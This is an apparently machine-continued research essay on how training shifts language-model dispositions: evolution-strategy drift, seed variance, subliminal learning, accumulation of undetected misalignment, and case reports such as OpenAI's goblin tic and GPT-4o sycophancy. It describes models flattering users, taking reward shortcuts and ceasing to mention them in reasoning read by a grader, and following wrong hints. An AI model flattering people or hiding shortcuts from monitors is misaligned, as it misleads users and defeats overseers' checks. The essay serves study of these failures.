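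The wandering did coincide with changes on other tests. Over the four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so changes of that size could be sampling error. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the ES model's 3.7-point fall is too large to be sampling error.

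Hoy and colleagues also measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted on each task during each stage of training. In all twelve combinations of a training stage and a task not trained in that stage, the median shift over three seeds was larger under ES than under GRPO. The size of the difference is much less certain. The shift on untrained tasks averaged 53 per cent of the shift on the trained task under ES and 23 per cent under GRPO, with standard deviations between seeds of 41 and 11 points. GRPO also produced large side effects in one seed, where training on chemistry shifted the answers to reading questions about a hundred times as much as in the median seed.

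Right after ES training on the Countdown puzzles, accuracy on them averaged 74.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points between seeds. Three tasks later, once selection for Countdown accuracy had stopped, it averaged 64.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Drift should make replicates diverge like this, but nearly all the divergence came during the last task, so one bad run may be responsible. In the Llama model, which Hoy and colleagues trained with a single seed, Countdown accuracy fell steadily from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent under ES but rose slightly under GRPO.

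### The dispute over forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had already reported heavier losses in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 Countdown puzzles and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description. The model stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. Under GRPO, the score stayed stable. By step 500, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had, and Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to this movement.

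In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a fourth on the harder DeepScaleR set. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet average accuracy on tasks the models weren't trained on changed by between −0.5 and +1.4 points. They suggest that the model in the earlier study had overfitted its 200 puzzles, adapting to them at the expense of everything else.

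The ratio to GRPO is a poor way to compare these studies, because it also depends on how far GRPO moved, and GRPO's settings differed. The formula gives a better measure, the typical movement of a single weight, α√(T/N):

| Run | Weights in model | Training examples | Steps | Typical movement | Untrained abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | 1.5 to 7 billion | About 7,500 | About 230 | 0.0007 | −0.5 to +1.4 points |
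| Ba and colleagues, DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | About 40,000 | About 630 | 0.0011 | +1.1 points |
| Hoy and colleagues, first task | 4 billion | 200 | 100 | 0.0014 | MMLU −0.5 points |
| Abdi and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 200 | About 500 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag about −10% |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 4 billion | 800 | 400 | 0.0027 | MMLU −3.7 points |

Much of the disagreement disappears in this comparison. Ba and colleagues used a smaller step size, so their models wandered only about a third to a half as far per weight as the model that forgot most. The results are consistent with the view that wandering causes forgetting once it goes far enough. They are also consistent with the overfitting explanation, because the runs with the least wandering also had the most training examples. Abdi and colleagues reused the same 200 puzzles throughout, while Ba and colleagues went through their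 problems only once or twice.

One result favours wandering as the cause. Hoy and colleagues found that moving a model's weights in random directions, which cannot overfit anything, lowered its MMLU and IFEval scores in much the same way as moving them along the ES update. Training with shuffled scores would be a cleaner test, since it would keep the wandering and remove the overfitting. If the HellaSwag score still fell by 10 per cent, overfitting to the puzzles could not be the cause.

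### Which changes carry the gains

Ba and colleagues also argue that most of the movement is irrelevant because a small subset of larger changes produces the gains. They reset the smallest changes to zero and tested the models again. When they reset about 78 per cent of the changed weights, the three models that had improved kept nearly all of their gains. At about 92 per cent, one of them lost two fifths of its gain and another four fifths. (The fourth model had not improved in the first place.)

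This is weaker evidence that learning was concentrated in a few weights than it seems, because a random walk also produces many small changes and a few large ones. In these models, roughly the largest fifth of the changes account for about 70 per cent of the squared distance. Suppose the useful part of the update were a tiny push on every weight. A weight pushed slightly upward is more likely to end with a large increase than a large decrease, so the large changes would contain more than their share of the push. A rough calculation for normally distributed changes suggests that keeping only the largest fifth would preserve about two thirds of the useful part. The experiment therefore shows that most of the small changes are unnecessary, but not that learning took place in only a few weights. If learning was concentrated in this way, the largest changes should fall on the same weights in runs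 with different seeds.

### Variety of answers

GRPO tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers, and Ba and colleagues find that ES better preserves the model's ability to get a question right at least once in many attempts. They sampled 32 answers to each question and counted how often at least one was right. In the three GSM8K models, this figure, averaged over the untrained tasks, rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points under ES and fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points under GRPO. GRPO did better when the model had only one attempt.

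Some of these tests are multiple-choice, so a model can succeed within 32 attempts merely by varying its guesses. On the science test GPQA, which has four options per question, the smallest model was right 21 per cent of the time before training, which is worse than guessing. Yet it found the right answer within 32 attempts 94 per cent of the time. The results on GSM8K are more convincing because guessing rarely helps there. ES found a right answer to 96.6 to 98.1 per cent of the problems, compared with 95.3 to 97.4 per cent for GRPO, and did better than GRPO on all three models.

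### Reducing the wandering

A developer can reduce the wandering without giving up progress. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the expected movement in the rewarded direction unchanged but halves the squared distance due to wandering. Doubling the number of copies has the same effect. Either change doubles the number of evaluations.

Noise that takes less computation to generate can make larger populations practical. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, analysed a method that builds the noise for each weight matrix from two short lists of random numbers instead of drawing every entry separately. For a matrix 4,096 entries wide, they calculate that this increases the sampling variance by only 0.098 per cent. *Hyper-ES* (2026) instead restricts the search to a few promising directions, which lowers d. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*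 (2026) gives this approach some support, finding that the useful part of a random search lies in a consistent, low-dimensional set of directions.

### From weights to dispositions

Weights can move a long way without behaviour changing much. Qiu and colleagues used ES to train a 7-billion-weight model to give concise answers. After 1,000 steps with α = 0.0005, a typical weight should have moved by about 0.003, further than in any run in the table above. Yet the model's output probabilities on test prompts had shifted less than under GRPO. The rewarded disposition varied little across four runs, with an average conciseness score of 0.889 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The shift in output probabilities, which the reward did not control, varied much more, with a standard deviation of about a third of its average.

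That training targeted conciseness, however. None of these studies tested honesty or any other disposition that the reward ignored, so they cannot show whether such dispositions wander along with the weights. The random-walk calculation gives some reason to expect small changes. If honesty depended on the weights in a roughly linear way, only movement along one direction would affect it, and random drift moves the model very little along any single direction, however many weights it has. But the losses on MMLU and HellaSwag suggest that many small movements can combine to damage an ability, and they might damage a disposition in the same way.

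A developer could test this by training with ES on maths problems under several seeds and measuring honesty at regular intervals. If honesty drifts in the simple linear way, its variance between seeds should grow in proportion to the number of steps and halve when the number of copies doubles, while its average stays the same. A decline in every seed would instead suggest that the wandering causes general damage or that the maths reward selects against honesty.

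## Experiments that follow a disposition through training

In 2026 a researcher fine-tuned copies of two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to tend to write insecure code. The researcher then measured this disposition again after every round of selection. The experiment belongs to value dynamics, the study of how a model's values change when the model helps to produce its own training data.

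In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the disposition on separate prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For gambling, this was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, a fixed copy of the original model scored the trained model's answers to three questions about its own coding habits.

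### Spread and agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the disposition among the six answers to a prompt. Agreement is the correlation between the disposition and the judge's preferences. Their product predicts the selection differential, a breeder's term for the difference between the average disposition of the kept answers and that of all six. If half the answers choose the gamble, the spread is 0.5, and with an agreement of 0.4 the share of gambles should be about 20 percentage points higher among the kept answers than among all six. Over 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the actual differentials (R² = 0.80).

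Breeders' formulas include a third factor, the intensity of selection, which depends on the proportion the breeder keeps. For the best two of six draws from a normal distribution, it is about 0.95, so leaving it out makes little difference. If the judge had kept only one answer in six, the factor would have been about 1.27.

The high R² is partly arithmetic, because Price's equation defines the effect of selection as a covariance. The result on inheritance is more informative. The researcher predicted that the disposition in the next round would equal its average among the kept answers, which assumes a heritability of 1. Over 340 rounds, the average error of this forecast was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change.

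The advantage was larger over whole runs. The researcher predicted final values using only measurements from the first round, with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the change came in the first few rounds, as one would expect if the answers become more alike and the judge has less to choose between.

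Chance enters this process at three points: the researcher measures the disposition from a limited number of answers, the judge's choices scatter around the predicted differential, and training does not land exactly on the average of the kept answers. The researcher estimated the size of each error from the real runs and added it to simulated ones:

| | Simulated runs | Real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated change from round to round | 0.709 | 0.648 |
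| Changes of direction per run | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Standard deviation of final values | 0.387 | 0.370 |

The predictions match the real runs well, but this is not an independent test because the noise estimates came from those runs. The predicted ranges were slightly too wide, since 89 per cent of the final values fell inside ranges meant to contain 80 per cent.

Even a judge with no preference about gambling would cause some drift. Suppose there are 100 prompts, and exactly three of the six answers to each are gambles. The share of gambles among the kept answers would typically differ from one half by about 3 percentage points after a single round. Over ten such rounds, the drift would typically reach about 10 points, in either direction.

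The researcher also tried changing each quantity directly. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the disposition had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the judge's preferences could then shift the disposition again. In another run, a model had almost reached the top of the risk scale when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the safest answer. Agreement became −1 and the trend reversed. Each result comes from a single experiment.

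### Chance can set the direction of selection

In one set of runs that differed only in their seed, the disposition rose in some and fell in others. The researcher attributes this to changes in agreement during training. A judge's preference depends on the answers it is given, and training changes those answers. Small accidental differences early in training can therefore alter which answers the judge prefers later.

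Once agreement in a run is clearly positive or negative, selection is acting in that run, and a larger sample of answers would make its effect more reliable. The direction of selection in each run was set by chance, so a sign test across these runs would find no consistent direction and might suggest drift. Something similar may have happened in the seeds that collapsed under a faulty judge. A developer can distinguish this from ordinary drift by measuring agreement in every run, since the final values alone do not reveal it.

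One person ran the experiment as a five-week project, using two model families and short loops. The models learned by imitating selected answers, so the results may not apply to GRPO, in which models also learn from rejected answers. The experiment also measured insecure code indirectly, through the models' descriptions of their coding habits, which may not match the code they write.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

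Researchers knew before today's language models that replicate training runs can score alike on a task and behave differently elsewhere. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. On pairs that differed only in swapping subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test do not determine which of many equally good models the procedure will produce.

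Differences of this kind can survive later training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 pretrained models the same safety training and compared which prompts each model refused. The refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run, 0.811 between pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 between runs on different data.

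Fine-tuning adds variation of its own. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment with five fine-tuned models for each combination of starting model and dataset, differing only in seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning still made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so chance affected the size of the change but not its direction, as with Falconer's mice.

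Models with equal scores do not always differ in such ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after training on one narrow task. They varied the learning schedule, looking for runs that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. Here the broad misbehaviour seems closely tied to the narrow skill, so a different seed would be unlikely to separate them.

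Seed effects may also shrink as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the output probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Only the larger models became more alike again late in training. Common words also converged more reliably than rare ones. If dispositions behave like words, broad ones should be more reproducible than rare habits, which agrees with the theory of sampling noise in GRPO.

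Evidence from large models is scarce because each replicate takes a lot of compute. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing set, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, but the largest of these models has only 410 million weights. Researchers often omit replicates even when fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a comparison of eight models and thirteen datasets, used one seed for each pair of model and dataset and acknowledges that its error estimates leave out variation between runs. An earlier survey of 85 language-processing papers, cited in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), found that 24 used a single fixed seed.

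### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a disposition from data that never mention it, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else. They then train a student model, which starts as a copy of the teacher without the instruction, on the remaining lists. After this training, the student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

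In replications by Nief and colleagues with 10,000 lists, a Qwen model's rate of answering "wolf" rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent with its default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the rate reached 97.9 per cent. The effect largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. It also depended on the capacity of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Which lists the teacher happened to write mattered much more than the random seed used to train the student, so two datasets from the same teacher could have very different effects even though no filter would tell them apart.

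Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the shared starting point. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher, after a small change, has weights θ₀ + Δ. On a given input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with Δ is η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different and the product could have either sign.

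The proof concerns the weights as a whole, so it does not guarantee that a particular trait transfers. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but many experiments change only the teacher's instructions. Nief and colleagues, for instance, found no transfer of a preference for dolphins. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than it acquires the teacher's trait.

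As recently as August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that transfer requires a shared starting model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found that it does not, although without one the effect is usually much weaker. They trained students on number lists from teachers that differed in specific ways, and counted the students that ended with a stronger preference than every control:

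| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |

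The medians leave out the unsuccessful students, so the real gap between the first row and the others is wider. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the students' general command of language. Most of these models had only 160 million weights. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights, which contradicts the claim that LoRA is necessary.

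Much of the hidden signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the untuned model's lists with a random draw that matched only the teacher's number frequencies. These lists retained 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animal without a teacher, by training them on uniformly random numbers and excluding selected numbers from the learning signal. The most effective numbers differed between models pretrained with the same recipe but different seeds or data orders, so the link between a number and an animal appears to be an accident of each pretraining run.

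Subliminal learning resembles hitchhiking in that a trait spreads along with something unrelated. But the original design involves no selection, because the student copies all the lists that pass the filter. Hitchhiking also involves separate genes, so a breeder can look for animals that carry only the useful one. In subliminal learning, the same weights influence both the numbers and the favourite animal, so there may be no examples with one and without the other. This is closer to what geneticists call pleiotropy, in which one gene affects two traits.

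### Hidden traits in a judge's scores

A reward can have the same effect, which makes the comparison with hitchhiking closer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small student models that wrote only lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal, such as elephants, and it scored each list by how likely it would have been to produce that list. In a paired run from the same weights, the judge preferred a different animal. Comparing the two students separates the effect of the judge's preference from the other effects of training.

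The student's preference shifted detectably towards the judge's in 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge, type of list and animal pair. The shifts were small. A mid-sized one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent, and the animal the student named hardly ever changed.

Kim and Choi derive the effect of the first update as a covariance, much like the selection term in Price's equation. The student's preference for elephants grows if the judge gives higher scores to lists that a student with a slightly stronger preference would be more likely to write. The student never mentions an animal, so the preference isn't rewarded directly but hitchhikes through shared weights. In two combinations, the researchers trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores. The students' outputs changed as much as before, but the difference in their preferences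 disappeared, which is strong evidence that the difference between the judges' scores had caused it.

They then tried judges that liked being rude, harsh or persuasive, with 40 pairs of runs for each of twelve combinations. By the end of training, six combinations showed a reliable shift in how the student described itself, four towards the judge's disposition and two away from it. The student's implied choices between descriptions moved by no more than about one percentage point. A judge's hidden disposition can therefore influence a student without making the student resemble the judge.

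Judges from another model family, or with 8 billion weights, produced no detectable transfer in any single combination. Most judges in real training also give a grade instead of a likelihood, and a coarse grade would leave many replies tied. But the effect persisted in two combinations when the researchers replaced the scores with ranks, so it does not require exact likelihoods.

### Do undetected traits accumulate?

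If training can change dispositions that nobody is measuring, unwanted ones might build up over many rounds. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a strong form of this idea in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* They suppose that developers repeatedly modify a system that was aligned at first, meaning it behaved as intended. Each modification may change its dispositions slightly. The developers correct the bad changes they detect, but the ones they miss remain, so undetected misalignment becomes steadily more common.

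The weak point is the assumption that undetected traits remain. Random change can remove a trait as well as create one, even when nothing selects against it. Suppose 1,000 hidden traits are possible, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in every new version of a model. If traits never disappeared, a model would have two on average after 20 versions. If each trait had a 5 per cent chance of disappearing per version, the average would be about 1.3 after 20 versions and would never exceed 2.

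An unreliable test lowers the limit further. If it found and removed each trait one time in five, the average would settle at about 0.4. But this holds only if the test's failures are independent. If the test misses the same traits every time, repeating it will not remove them.

Misalignment will therefore keep growing only if random change creates it more often than it removes it. Clymer and colleagues consider one reason this might happen, which is that a model may have many more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned. Even then, training would have to be able to move the model gradually from one state to the other without a loss of performance, and it would have to end more often in whichever state can take more forms. They know of no tests of these claims.

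A hidden trait may also make a model slightly worse at its work. Ordinary selection for performance then acts against the trait, even though no evaluation detects it. As with Ohta's nearly neutral mutations, this selection helps only if the drop in performance is large compared with the sampling noise.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 AI agents to see how fast misalignment might accumulate. Each agent had its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step. Only some misaligned agents were detectable, and the simulation replaced these with aligned agents whose properties came from the current population. Alignment declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps reduced it about as much as going from 10 to 100. By step 100, most of the less stable agents had already become misaligned, and those still aligned were mostly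 stable. Misalignment accumulated much faster when very stable agents were rarer at the start.

Their second simulation used gradient descent on four numbers, including the model's alignment and the accuracy of a detector. Alignment declined because training gradually made the detector less accurate. A large enough penalty for reducing the detector's accuracy kept alignment from falling to zero. However, the simulation included occasional small nudges that always pushed away from alignment, so it is a better model of weak misdirected selection than of drift.

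These simulations show that the outcome depends on rates that researchers have barely measured. Clymer and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor discouraged aligned behaviour, and found little change in its willingness to break the law to gain power. In GPT-4o-mini, misalignment first rose and then fell. The researchers call the results inconclusive. They think the hypothesis is probably either false or harmless in practice, partly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training for honesty or harmlessness, seemed mostly benign, but that model is now nearly two years old.

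Other studies have measured unintended changes that were not clearly random. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, and weaker during later training on preferred and rejected answers. They could predict the changes fairly well from the preference data alone (rank correlation 0.74). The data therefore pushed the values in a consistent direction, so a larger sample of the same data would not have prevented the decline. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports instead that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values and later preference training seldom changes them.

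The closest available figure for random change is the variation between seeds. Five fine-tuned models ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. If ten successive rounds of fine-tuning each added an independent error of that size, the standard deviation among replicate lines would be about 12 points. But the range comes from the most extreme case in its study, and it concerns harmfulness, which developers routinely measure.

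A line of descent also has to last long enough for changes to add up. Pretraining a new model from scratch starts a new line, although training it on an older model's output can pass on some of the older model's traits. The experiments with number lists suggest that this transfer is usually weak between models with different starting weights, but they do not cover ordinary text, which can carry much more information about the older model.

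Biologists measure how fast harmful mutations arise by keeping many separate lines and breeding each generation from one or a few randomly chosen individuals, so that selection has little opportunity to remove the mutations. A developer could similarly fine-tune many copies of a model through repeated rounds on neutral data, without choosing among them. The developer could use one set of evaluations to guide any corrections and keep a second set out of training to represent the traits that developers fail to detect. As in the test proposed for evolution strategies, a growing spread in the copies' scores around a stable average would indicate drift, while a steady decline in the average would be evidence for the asymmetry that the argument depends on.

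## Case reports from deployed and frontier models

AI companies seldom publish the results of training the same large model several times. Most of what outsiders know about unintended habits in these models comes from the companies' own accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI has described two cases, and Google one, in enough detail to compare drift with the other explanations.

### OpenAI's goblins

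In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

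Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated in responses written with the "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT users could choose this personality, which instructed the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction could account for part of the difference, since a model told to be playful will probably use more whimsical images even without special training.

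OpenAI then compared responses that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some containing neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest number that could produce this percentage (16 out of 21). If the reward did not depend on the words, a split at least this uneven among 21 independent datasets would occur about 3 per cent of the time, and less often with more datasets. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because OpenAI found the Nerdy reward by looking for a signal that stood out. But the reward that stood out was the one for the personality in which goblins were most common, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Drift is therefore a poor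 explanation for the general rise of creature words.

It is harder to tell whether the creature words hitchhiked on playfulness or earned reward themselves. OpenAI's account gives both explanations. It first attributes the habit to unusually high rewards for metaphors with creatures, which would be misdirected selection. It later says that training rewarded a playful style and that some of the rewarded examples contained the tic, which would be hitchhiking. The responses with goblins may have been the more playful ones, and OpenAI reports no test that scored the same responses with and without the creature words.

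OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy instruction, yet the habit spread to other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. We would expect this if the same weights produce both kinds of response. When training adds a fixed amount δ to a rare word's logit, the word's probability grows by a factor of about e^δ, however rare it was before. The absolute increase would still be much smaller without the instruction, because the word was much rarer there.

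The habit also spread through training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics as well, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

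Imitation can preserve a trait for many generations of models without any reward. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), an owl-related trait survived ten generations of training on numbers that earlier models had produced, but it weakened from 56 per cent of test responses in the first generation to 21 per cent in the tenth. Mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models became more frequent instead. Ordinary text full of goblins may transmit the habit more strongly than numbers do, or the reward may still have favoured goblins in GPT-5.5's training, which began before OpenAI had found the cause.

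OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added a standing instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppresses the habit without removing the disposition. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references back.

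Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI retired the personality, but this is weak evidence for OpenAI's diagnosis. The personality's responses contained two thirds of the mentions, so removing them would have lowered the total whatever the cause. OpenAI also changed the reward and the training data together, so even if a successor model never mentioned goblins, we could not tell which change had worked.

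None of this explains why the model settled on goblins, when dragons or hamsters would have suited a playful mentor just as well. The reward may have favoured goblins over other creatures, or the model may have mentioned them slightly more often from the start, which under the plain gradient can be enough to make them dominant in nearly every run. Goblins may also have appeared by luck in a few high-scoring responses early in training. In that case, the model would have come to mention whimsical creatures through selection, but goblins specifically through drift. Replicate runs of the Nerdy training would help to distinguish these explanations.

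### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

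Within days, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

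Two changes that are harmless separately can together reverse the direction of selection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery originally lowers a response's total reward by 0.10 on average, and that each change raises the reward for flattery by 0.06. With either change alone, flattery still lowers the total reward by 0.04, so training continues to discourage it. With both, flattery raises the total reward by 0.02 and starts to spread.

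Noise is an unlikely explanation for the episode. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even if only a small fraction rated responses, individual whims would largely average out and widely shared preferences would remain. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that supports this. Sharma and colleagues found that responses matching a user's stated view often received higher ratings. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, advice that validated people's behaviour made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

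Misdirected selection therefore explains the episode better, and collecting more ratings would probably have made the model more reliably sycophantic. However, OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare models trained with and without the new ratings. Reversing the whole update showed that something in it caused the sycophancy, but not which part.

Before the release, OpenAI ran small A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users. Users seemed to like the new model, but the tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the reward. They therefore shared some of its bias and were not an independent check on what the model had learned from the ratings.

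OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model, a decision it now considers wrong. This round of selection among whole models therefore favoured the same unwanted trait as training had.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

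Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut to the reward instead of doing the task. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

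*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main results. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have increased from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61 per cent drop in vocabulary would reflect a change in how the model wrote about shortcuts rather than in how often it took them.

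This is a clear case of misdirected selection. A grader that reads the reasoning can penalise a shortcut more easily when the model mentions it, so among responses that took a shortcut, those that didn't mention it tended to score higher. The penalty selected against mentioning shortcuts but did little to select against taking them.

Unlike OpenAI's two accounts, Google's also included a comparison with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, although one run of each kind leaves some room for chance. The penalty may not have caused the 26 per cent increase in signs of shortcuts, since shortcuts that earn reward often spread during training anyway.

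Similar errors have affected released models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic's disclosure that it accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of its models' written reasoning to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. Exposure alone does not show that the models learned to hide anything, because that depends on whether what they wrote in their reasoning affected the reward.

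### What a single case can show

Each of these accounts describes what happened once, and repeating the same training might have produced a different result. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) demonstrated this with a form of sycophancy. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and added to each question a hint that another person had suggested a particular option. They then tested whether the model would follow wrong hints.

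When training hints were right half the time, one of three seeds produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. When hints were right 75 or 90 per cent of the time, two of three seeds did at each level. Models did not learn the habit with less accurate hints or none. Soubki and colleagues call it hitchhiking, but following a fairly accurate hint also earns reward directly while the model is still bad at sums. Doing the sums would eventually have earned more reward, since models trained without hints reached 99 per cent accuracy. Chance may have determined which habit spread first, as it probably did in the runs that collapsed because of a faulty judge. A company that trained such a model only once could have published either result.

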